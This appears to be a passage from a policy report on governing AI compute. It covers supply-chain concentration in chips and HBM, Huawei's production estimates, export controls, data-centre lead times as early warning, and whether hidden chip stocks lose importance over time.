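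No single index can suit every kind of inference. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) explains that the balance of arithmetic and memory an agent needs varies with its task and the design of its model. Artificial Analysis instead measures how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt, which is more useful to an operator who is short of electricity. If export officials based a limit on either measure, chipmakers would have a reason to design products just below that limit. If a chip registry recorded each chip's exact model and how its owner had connected it to others, officials wouldn't have to settle on one measure, because they could recalculate the chips' total capacity whenever the work that mattered changed.

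## Will chip production stay in few hands?

As the number of chipmakers grows, it becomes harder to keep a complete chip registry and to refuse a buyer. Several companies now compete with Nvidia in designing AI chips, but nearly all of those outside China depend on the same manufacturer and the same three memory firms. China is building a separate supply chain, which still produces little by comparison.

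### The chain step by step

| Step | Leading firms | Their position | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Only seller of the machines | Prototype parts only |
| Making the processor | TSMC (Taiwan) | Makes nearly all AI processors designed outside China | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 | CXMT, XMC |
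| Packaging | TSMC | Packages the chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |
| Design | Nvidia (United States) | About two-thirds of computing power shipped at the end of 2025 | Huawei, Cambricon |

The memory shares come from Counterpoint Research, as reported in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, and add up to 101% because of rounding. Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, put TSMC's share of AI data-centre processors at "essentially 100%", but that figure can't include the processors SMIC makes for Huawei.

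Lithography is the hardest step to enter. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that EUV machines print using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nanometres. The shorter wavelength prints finer patterns in fewer steps but is very difficult to produce. In current machines, a laser turns tiny droplets of hot metal into a plasma that gives off the light. ASML's 2007 demonstration equipment had a source of about 10 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Chipmakers have had 250-watt sources for volume production only since 2018, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. The light source is only one part of a machine whose components come from more than 800 suppliers.

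Langdao Silex, a Chinese start-up, showed a 15-watt prototype light source in the autumn of 2026 and expects to take three to five more years to commercialise the technology. According to Tom's Hardware, the company seems to measure power at the plasma, before any optics collect the light, so its source may be weaker than ASML's early ones. Huawei executive Richard Yu has confirmed that China is developing its own EUV machines, but *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that he gave no date.

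China has made more progress with DUV. A Shanghai company has delivered its first five immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that the programme has moved on to testing in a chip factory. SMIC already makes chips much finer than 28 nanometres by printing each layer in several passes with DUV light. Chinese machines would therefore make SMIC's equipment supply more secure before they improved its chips.

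TSMC's lead in making processors comes partly from EUV and partly from its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put yields on 7-nanometre processes at about 90% for TSMC and below 50% for SMIC. SMIC's best process in volume production belongs to the 7-nanometre class, which Nvidia last used for an AI chip in 2020. Cost also keeps other firms out. GlobalFoundries, another contract manufacturer, could not fund development of the most advanced processes.

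To make HBM, a manufacturer grinds memory chips down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, stacks them, and runs thousands of electrical connections through the stack. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, still makes no HBM in volume ten years after it was founded. CNews's *Дерзкий новичок из Китая* (2026) dates its founding to 2016 and puts its share of the world market for ordinary memory at 2% or less in 2021 and 10% in the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026 ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported that CXMT would probably miss its target of producing HBM3, an older generation, in the first half of the year. By October the company was preparing limited production of the newer HBM3E, with yields of 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3.

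Packaging and memory are the steps in chip production most specific to AI. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity and of the world's high-bandwidth memory, measured by value, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers. An inspector counting AI chips would therefore do better to watch the packaging lines, where almost everything is an AI chip, than the wafer factories, where most of the advanced wafers go into other products.

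### More designers, the same suppliers

Nvidia's position has weakened most in chip design. Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, an American chip company. Epoch AI estimates that TPU shipments through Broadcom rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their combined computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because more were newer models. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is 23 million H100-equivalents, so these TPUs added about a third as much computing power as Nvidia's chips do in an average quarter.

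Other companies are following Google. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Broadcom is also increasing shipments of chips for OpenAI and Meta. Amazon develops its Trainium chips with help from Marvell and Alchip. Broadcom's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in the comparison, says Google's latest TPU performs at least as well as Nvidia's newest chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

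These companies could enter because a designer doesn't need a factory. A company that runs its own software on its own chips also has less need to persuade outside programmers to leave CUDA, the Nvidia software platform that most of them know. But the new designs rely on existing supply chains. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* counts the same three inputs for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon: TSMC's advanced wafers, TSMC's packaging and HBM. Measured by spending, dependence on the memory firms has grown. Epoch AI finds that memory rose from 52% to 63% of these companies' spending on chip components between early 2024 and the end of 2025.

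A chip registry could still start from one company's output, because TSMC's records would cover both Nvidia's chips and Google's. Keeping chips from a particular buyer is harder, because TSMC sells to designers and doesn't necessarily know who ends up with a finished chip. A government that wants to do this now has to get several designers to cooperate, or threaten to stop TSMC from supplying any designer that refuses.

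### Huawei's output

In China's separate chip supply chain, Huawei is the leading designer, SMIC makes the processors, and CXMT and the smaller XMC are developing the memory. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. The gap in computing power is much larger. Huawei's chips will provide the equivalent of 880,000 H100s against Nvidia's 23 million, or just under 4% as much. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei reaches at most 6% of Nvidia's total.

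| Ascend model | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM, smuggled in 2026 |

Only about a sixth of these chips use Chinese HBM. The rest of Huawei's production depends on foreign stocks that are running out, smuggling, or a compromise in the chip's design. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as HBM of its own design, but Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* notes that the company doesn't say who makes it. Epoch AI infers from the chip's low bandwidth and a purported photograph that the memory is closer to the kind used in phones.

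Outsiders have struggled to count these chips. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. Epoch AI now puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, had used 800,000 as a deliberately high assumption, double the highest figure he considered realistic. His main conclusion still holds, because he calculated that even this many chips would give Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power. But a fourfold error would make a chip registry useless, and this one arose because the makers' records were in China.

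A small share of Nvidia's output can also be a large amount of compute. On the earlier assumptions, 880,000 H100-equivalents could complete five simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's in 90 days. In practice, Huawei's chips will go to many customers, most of whom also need them for inference, and the chips perform below their specifications because Huawei's software is less mature. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's 4% is reassuring if the goal is to keep China behind, but it would be far too much to leave out of a treaty that caps training at 10^24 FLOP.

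### Why memory is the limit

High-end AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so Huawei's supply of HBM limits how many it can finish. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) but had enough memory to complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips. That estimate now looks too low, probably because SemiAnalysis underestimated Huawei's stocks. Chinese firms had bought about 13 million HBM stacks before an American ban took effect around the end of 2024. Each stack held 16 gigabytes and Huawei's 910C chip uses 128, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. This is at least one clear precedent for Barnett's warning that states will stockpile ahead of a ban.

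Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It also considers what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone and divides Nvidia's advantage into two parts.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the third. On this basis, Huawei's output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028. The memory gap shrinks because CXMT is expanding its HBM production from an estimated 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. But Nvidia gets more computing power from each gigabyte as its processors improve, and Huawei can't keep up. By 2028, slow processors will hold Huawei back nearly as much as scarce memory.

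The 1% figure covers only chips with HBM, so it doesn't include everything China could make without foreign parts. It leaves out Huawei's 950PR, whose slower memory may well be Chinese. Each 950PR has about half the peak speed of an H100, so 750,000 of them amount to roughly 380,000 H100-equivalents. Adding these would raise Huawei's 2026 output of chips with only Chinese memory from 0.5% to about 2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's published plans don't include more chips of this type, though the company could return to them if HBM stayed scarce.

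The forecast also depends on timing. Epoch AI treats CXMT's capacity figures as year-end rates and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. Together, these assumptions cut the 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. They matter less in later years, and even four times as much output in 2026 would be only 2% of Nvidia's. Huawei gains more if output is measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. Bandwidth is the more relevant measure for much inference work, and on that measure Huawei's output from Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

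Smuggled memory could add to this, but probably not enough to bring Huawei close to Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese firms supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese firms would make 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, but it approaches the total that the five largest designers had shipped by the end of 2025.

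### Why Huawei's processors will stay behind

Chipmakers can speed up a processor by packing transistors more densely, making the die larger, or joining more dies in one package. Without EUV, SMIC achieves about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until at least 2030. SMIC's next process should increase density by only 20%. Huawei nevertheless plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies and more dies per package.

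Larger dies are harder to make because each is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI dies working. Huawei's longer-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack one layer of processor on another. Both layers have to work, so about half of the stacked phone chips would be good (70% of 70%), but fewer than 2% of the stacked AI chips. A manufacturer can improve these odds by testing dies before joining them and by using smaller dies, which Huawei already does in the Ascend 950.

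Huawei began using LogicFolding in a phone chip in 2026 but doesn't plan to use it in an AI chip until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors in 2028, made on a much finer process. Epoch AI therefore thinks Huawei will remain three to four years behind per chip until at least 2030.

Huawei is more competitive in large systems. Its forthcoming Atlas 950 links 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's current racks link 72. But distant chips in the Huawei system share connections, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this slows them down. Results from a large training run on one of these systems would be better evidence than either company's specifications.

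### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei's progress so far owes a good deal to dies made by TSMC, even though American rules barred TSMC from making advanced AI processors for Huawei. Officially, TSMC made the dies for Sophgo, another Chinese company, but analysts who took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B found that its dies matched Sophgo's. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities, and maintains that it followed the rules.

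Published figures for the number of dies differ. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate of more than 2 million, shipped to various Huawei shell companies, while McGuire says nearly 3 million in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo in 2024. If all three describe the same shipments, Huawei paid roughly $170 to $250 per die. But the figures cover different periods and buyers, so they may describe different shipments, and the public evidence doesn't support a range narrower than 2 to 3 million.

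Each of these dies has about 38% of an H100's peak speed. If every die had ended up in a working chip, together they would have supplied between 760,000 and 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the finished chips smuggled into China through 2025. Concentration made this breach possible to stop, because only one manufacturer had to cut off the supply. But it didn't help anyone notice in time, because the company that placed the order with TSMC wasn't the real customer.

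### Whether the controls created a competitor

Huang argues that American controls have built up the rivals they were meant to hold back. Part of this is wrong, because China wanted its own chip industry well before the October 2022 controls. In 2015, the government named semiconductors as a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan. CXMT was founded in 2016, and a national AI plan of 2017 identified hardware as one of China's weak points. All three came before the United States first restricted Huawei's access to American technology in 2019.

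The controls could still have sped up the effort. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that its production of Ascends quadrupled in 2025 and will nearly double in 2026. CXMT raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) in its July 2026 share listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. The research firm Bernstein expects Chinese suppliers' share of China's chipmaking equipment market to rise from 28% in 2026 to 52% in 2028. Blablová and Rahman mention enormous state investment funds and subsidies since 2017 but don't give a total.

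Much of this growth would have been possible without the controls on AI chips. CXMT made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026 by selling ordinary memory during a worldwide shortage. Foreign companies still sell flash memory, the kind that stores files, in China, but the Chinese firm YMTC had 38.5% of the Chinese market in the second quarter of 2026, ahead of Samsung's 33.5%, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's survey. Chinese firms can evidently win customers from foreign ones without an American ban, at least where they can match the technology.

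Huang's case is stronger when limited to controls on finished AI chips, because these send Nvidia's would-be customers to Huawei. In September 2026 Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised prices by 20% to 50%, which suggests buyers had few alternatives, although higher memory costs also played a part. More customers also means more programmers finding faults in Huawei's software, and Epoch AI thinks this could improve the software faster than the specifications suggest.

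Controls on equipment, memory and TSMC's services have the opposite effect because they limit how many chips Huawei can make for those customers. McGuire points out that the Ascend 950 has less processing power than its predecessor, the 910C. He suggests that Huawei had relied on TSMC for its best dies and that SMIC couldn't match them. If he is right, free access to TSMC, HBM and ASML's machines would have made Huawei a stronger designer than it is now, but also left it dependent on foreign suppliers who could later cut it off. The controls have probably made Huawei a weaker competitor to Nvidia and given China more reason to build a supply chain that nobody else can interrupt.

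The United States could in principle sell China finished chips while still withholding the equipment to make them. That would take customers from Huawei, but it would also add greatly to China's computing power. McGuire considers sales of 3 million H200s in one year, more than three times Huawei's estimated output for 2026. He calculates that China could not itself make that much compute in a year before 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Beijing might also refuse the chips, as it did with the H20. McGuire thinks that refusal was a negotiating tactic. If Beijing was instead protecting Huawei, lifting the controls would not bring Huawei's customers back to Nvidia.

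Nobody can observe what China would have built without the controls, so an estimate would need to separate their effect from those of Chinese subsidies, the memory shortage and the worldwide rise in demand for AI, which all happened over the same few years. Production figures alone won't help, because both sides expected Chinese production to grow. Documents showing how Chinese companies and ministries changed their budgets after October 2022 would help.

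### Which governments have the leverage

Concentration gives leverage to the governments that host the firms, and most countries host none. Where one firm dominates, a single government may be able to cut off supply, as the Netherlands can with EUV machines. For HBM, South Korea's two companies earn 83% of the revenue, so a ban that didn't cover them would accomplish little. The United States has so far dealt with this partly by applying its own rules to foreign firms, including its ban on selling HBM to China.

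Export controls on the equipment for stacking chips differ between countries. Epoch AI lists the tools Huawei's suppliers would need for LogicFolding and finds that the controls don't cover most of those that form the stack. For the machines that etch vertical channels through the silicon, the controls cover the American supplier Lam Research but not its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. The Dutch firm Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond dies together, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal of Chinese demand. Those sales also give Besi, and perhaps the Dutch government, a reason to resist further restrictions.

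A second supply chain in China weakens this leverage but doesn't make chips impossible to count, because that chain also has few firms. SMIC makes most of China's advanced processors, and CXMT and XMC are the only likely domestic sources of HBM over the next few years. If Beijing joined an agreement and opened those companies' records, inspectors could count Chinese chips much as they would count TSMC's. Without Beijing's cooperation, they would have to rely on estimates like those for Huawei's 2025 output, which range from 200,000 to 800,000 chips.

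## Do long lead times give governments warning?

A government may be able to foresee growth in another country's compute even if it can't read that country's chip records. Lead time is the time between a decision to build or order something and its first use. Chip factories, power lines and data centres all have long lead times, so anyone who wants far more compute has to start preparing years ahead, often where others can see. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments use data on compute to forecast who will have advanced AI in coming years.

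Long lead times give governments the most warning of large increases in the world's total compute. They give less warning of individual sites, some of which have been built in months, and none when someone repurposes chips they already own.

### The stages before a site opens

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer can rent up to $30 million of compute almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about six months, and building a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years. A site that also needs a large power plant takes two to three years.

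Beyond that scale, chip production has to grow. A manufacturer needs about two years to upgrade a factory, including 12 to 18 months waiting for machines from ASML, and four to five years to build and equip a new one. CXMT's expected expansion of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) production will take two years. The largest chip designers already use nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, so they also need new packaging lines before they can sell many more chips.

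The table gives a rough schedule for an American site with a gigawatt of IT power. Several steps overlap, and the factory steps are needed only if existing factories can't supply the chips.

| Time before first use | Step | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 years | A manufacturer starts a new chip factory | Anyone, though not where the chips will go |
| 4 years | The developer asks a utility for power | The utility and grid operator; the public may see only totals |
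| 2–3 years | Builders start a power plant, if the site needs one | Permit offices and anyone with satellite images |
| 2 years | A manufacturer orders machines to upgrade a factory | The manufacturer and ASML |
| 1–2 years | Contractors clear the land | Anyone with satellite images |
| 6–8 months | The developer buys chips, and manufacturers make them | The companies involved |
| 5 months | Builders finish the roof and start fitting out the inside | Anyone with satellite images |
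| A few weeks | The first racks arrive | Staff and suppliers |

The property company JLL puts the average American wait for power at four years, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022, according to Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center*. The five months for fitting out comes from Epoch AI, which normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation.

The time it takes to build a chip factory rarely matters for a single data center. With hardware like that at Colossus 2, a gigawatt supports about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, less than three weeks of Nvidia's estimated 2026 output. A developer who can outbid other buyers therefore doesn't have to wait for a new factory. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, so factories are a good place to count them. But a government that sees a new factory being built learns only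 that the world's compute will grow, not who will get it.

Once construction starts, outsiders can often estimate more specifically when a data center will open. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* used building progress and permits to forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would open its first phase in March 2026 and be complete by September 2027, and that the first phase of Meta's Hyperion would open in January 2028. In China, Epoch AI saw one new building under construction at Huawei's Horinger site in August 2026 and expects it to open in February 2028, which is 18 months' notice.

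These forecasts can be wrong by months. Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five sites to reach a gigawatt during 2026. By November, Epoch AI listed only one site with a gigawatt of IT power. Counting cooling and other overheads, at most three had reached a gigawatt.

### The Texas queue

A request for grid power is often the earliest sign of a large site, but it is the least reliable. In August 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the state's grid operator, had requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the record demand on its system. Data centres accounted for about 90% of the new requests, according to Utility Dive. That is roughly 427 gigawatts. By comparison, the 96 AI data centres in Epoch AI's database, which hold nearly half the world's AI compute, have a total capacity of 19.6 gigawatts.

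In April, ERCOT forecast a peak demand of 368 gigawatts in 2032, but Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) reports that ERCOT itself considers its forecasts wrong. To join the queue, a company only had to fill in a form. Speculators applied without land or money, and serious developers applied in several places while deciding where to build. BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests* (2026) reports an earlier count of 233 gigawatts, of which 128 gigawatts came from applicants who had not submitted any studies for ERCOT to review.

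Nobody knows what share of these projects developers will finish. lli-radar's *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, an unofficial tally of ERCOT's slides, puts the operating share of the May 2026 queue at 0.9%. That is too low to use as a forecast, because most of the requests were recent. The 2022 queue is a fairer comparison, at about 38 gigawatts. Even if all 3.9 operating gigawatts came from that queue, developers had completed only about a tenth of it by March 2026. ERCOT could show the actual completion rate by publishing the outcomes of each year's requests.

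Taking such a queue at face value could be dangerous. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure for the United States to build more of its own. A rival that believed the Texas figures might speed up its own construction.

Better signs that a data centre will be built come later. Joshua Rhodes, a researcher at the University of Texas, suggests in KERA News' *As data centers flock to Texas* (2026) that officials check whether a developer has land, financing and equipment on order. ERCOT's new review process starts with projects that already have land and financing. According to Utility Dive, about 300 data centres of at least 75 megawatts were going through it in August. Together they would need at least 22 gigawatts, still more than all the sites Epoch AI covers. Texas is also introducing a $100,000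 fee for connection requests, but a gigawatt site costs about $38 billion, so the fee won't discourage well-funded developers from applying in several places.

Land and financing don't guarantee that a planned data centre will be completed. Crusoe, the company building OpenAI's Abilene site, cut its plans for another Texas data centre from seven buildings to three or four. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and that the town of Lordstown, where OpenAI has another site, has banned future data centres.

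### Sites that go up quickly

xAI's first Colossus cluster in Memphis is the best-known case of a site that gave little warning. Elon Musk said that xAI brought 100,000 H100s online in 122 days, a job that others had told the company would take two years. The dates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* give 131 days, from a new road on 24 April 2024 to the full 100,000 chips on 2 September. Fortune (2024) says that xAI chose the site only in June. That is hard to reconcile with roadworks in April, but it suggests that the public had about three months' notice. By Nvidia's account, which Lockwood cites in his notes on the cluster, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

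xAI saved time by skipping two of the slowest steps. It converted a former Electrolux building instead of putting up a new one, and it ran portable gas generators instead of waiting for enough power from the grid. At Colossus 2 it placed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval sooner there. A four-year average wait for grid power therefore isn't a minimum.

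Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the start of land clearing to 28 February 2025. The first cluster, with 278,000 H100-equivalents, was running by 19 October, less than eight months later. On the earlier assumptions, that cluster could have matched Grok 4's training compute in 52 days. A government that assumed it had until the whole site was finished to act would have been too late for such a run.

The full 1.1 million H100-equivalents took 472 days, 341 more than the first Colossus cluster, for 11 times the compute. This fits Epoch AI's rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times, but two sites from one unusually fast builder are a weak test. Epoch AI says the true increase could be as low as four months. If the rule is right, governments will get the most notice of the biggest projects. Epoch AI calculates that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar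 cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

Colossus 2 also took longer than some observers expected. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that xAI reached 200 megawatts in six months, compared with about 15 months at other large sites, and could reach a gigawatt three months later. Reaching a gigawatt took about nine more months instead. But a government planning around typical construction times would have been wrong by much more, and it would have expected the capacity later than it arrived, which is more dangerous than expecting it too early.

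### Compute that needs no construction

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use the entire capacity of Colossus 1. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that the deal would give it more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. Anthropic had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold a year, but in the first quarter both grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold. The cluster could match Grok 4's training compute in less than two months. When Epoch AI checked the site in June, it found no major changes since February. The public knew about the transfer because the companies announced it, and anyone who relied on images would have missed it.

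Developers can get smaller amounts of computing power even faster. Google Cloud accepts some reservations between six hours and three days ahead. Epoch AI estimates that developers can rent enough chips for a training run of around 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A government trying to enforce that limit would get almost no warning from data center construction.

Small sites give little warning either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts. Seven sites of that size would hold enough chips for the 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example, before any losses from splitting the work among them. Each would use far less than the 75 megawatts at which Texas requires large electricity users to disclose information. The same paper estimates that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year,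 so in two years a site with the same computing speed would need only about 40% as much power.

Existing chips also determine how much warning a treaty would provide. MIRI's researchers define "breakout time" as the time a state would need to build dangerous AI after abandoning an agreement, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists its length as an open research question. If the state had kept its chips in monitored data centres, it could expel the inspectors and complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP within weeks at a site the size of Horinger. Scher and colleagues note that destroying chips would lengthen the breakout time. The state would then have to make or buy replacements, so the lead times for chips would matter again.

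### What changes while a site goes up

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. AI systems can improve a great deal in that time. One measure of their progress is the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks would take a skilled person. If that length doubles every four months, roughly the rate Anthropic gave in June 2026, it grows 64-fold in two years, for example from one hour to 64 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it grows about elevenfold.

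An analyst who sees a gigawatt site under construction can therefore estimate how many operations it will perform, but not what the models trained there will be able to do. Training methods will have changed by the time the site opens, and its users may be different too. By August 2026, Anthropic and the software company Cursor were using Colossus 2 alongside its owner.

A forecast of the quantity of compute can still help a government worried about the size of training runs. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier 2026) forecast in June 2026 that no site would have clearly more compute than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If that forecast is right, governments had at least a year before anyone could do a much faster training run at a single site. A developer could reach that speed sooner by linking several existing sites.

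### Whether anyone can act on the warning

Texas has shown that a government can stop data centres at a late stage. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres in the grid-connection queue, and ERCOT delayed its review of the first batch. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) quotes his instruction that any project violating the state's requirements "must be denied connection to the Texas grid".

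Abbott said his purpose was to keep the grid stable, and he complained that some data centres had not answered a survey about power and water. Neither concerns what a developer plans to train. The state law behind the audit requires large users to disclose information and cut their consumption when necessary (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). State agencies have asked for more authority over how data centres register and report, according to Akin's *Texas Pauses Data Center Interconnections Pending Statewide Audit* (2026). A developer that generated all its own power might not need a grid connection.

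A rule in President Biden's executive order, since revoked, was better suited to giving the federal government warning. It required companies that acquired or developed large computing clusters to report where they were and how much computing power they had, but it gave officials no authority to stop construction.

Winter and Bullock add that governments need a long time to build the expertise and institutions to govern AI well. Verification equipment also takes time to develop, up to two years even for the secure processor that inspectors could attach to existing chips. A government that needed the full two years and started when contractors cleared the land would finish at about the time a typical large site opened, but more than a year after the opening of a site built as fast as the first Colossus. If the government already had the equipment and the legal power to enter the site, the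 four months that Colossus took to build would be enough time to send inspectors.

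## Do older chips lose their importance fast enough?

A government that watches chip factories and construction sites can learn about future compute, but not where chips already sold have gone. Scher and colleagues note that some plans for international control leave out searching for existing chips. One argument for leaving it out is that newer chips will soon make the old ones unimportant. This is plausible if production keeps growing quickly and governments mainly care who has the largest share of the world's compute, but much less plausible if governments limit production or if a fairly small amount of compute is dangerous.

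### The case for controlling new production

Chips already sold have many owners, some of whom have moved or resold them. Barnett adds that smuggled chips may be missing from the sales and financial records investigators would normally use. New chips come from a few factories, where inspectors could record each one before it shipped.

New chips also soon matter more than old ones. Figures from Epoch AI imply that H100s and H200s accounted for only about 1% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that a newer model, the B300, already provided most of the computing power Nvidia was selling.

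Suppose inspectors can't find 600,000 H100-equivalents, 3% of the roughly 20 million shipped by the end of 2025. This is close to Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI also finds that quarterly sales grow 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at the same rate, it will reach 50 million after one year, 125 million after two and about 310 million after three. The table shows the hidden chips' share of the total in this case and three others.

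| New production | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Total stock grows 1.5-fold a year | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Sales stay at 4.5 million H100-equivalents a quarter, the late-2025 rate | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Production stops | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

At 1.5-fold growth, the hidden share would take almost seven years, instead of three, to fall to 0.2%. If production stopped and governments destroyed half of the chips they knew about, the hidden share would rise to 5.8%.

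The 2.5-fold rate may not last. Epoch AI's data show hints of a slowdown, but this may be only a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia's latest accounts did not yet include sales of its new Rubin chips.

### How long chips keep working

A chip can lose importance because it breaks, because it is no longer worth running, or because total computing power grows and the chip becomes a smaller part of it. Only breakage reduces how much computing a hidden stock of chips can do.

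Large training runs can stop often even when their chips last for years. When Meta trained OPT-175B, an early large language model, on 992 A100s, it had to restart the run more than 105 times, about once every 14 hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). If each restart had meant a dead chip, Meta would have lost a tenth of the cluster in two months and all of it in about a year and a half. But A100s are still in commercial use six years after their release, so most restarts probably had other causes. A run can stop because of a faulty network link or a memory error, and then resume on the same chips.

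*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) analyses two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large system that includes A100s and H100s. Some errors in the links between chips didn't interrupt the user's job, because the hardware detected them and sent the data again. The study projects that larger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cope with failures. This capacity would cover for machines while they are unavailable, so the figure doesn't measure how many chips die.

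Meta's Llama 3.1 training run gives a rough idea of how fast chips might break. If each of its 419 unexpected interruptions had destroyed one chip, the cluster would have lost about 17% of its chips a year, and 57% would still work after three years. At that rate, a hidden stock of 600,000 chips would take about seven years to fall below the 160,000 needed to match Grok 4's training compute in 90 days. The true rate is probably lower, since many interruptions leave the chips intact. But chips may fail more often as they age, and a secret owner would have trouble getting spare parts.

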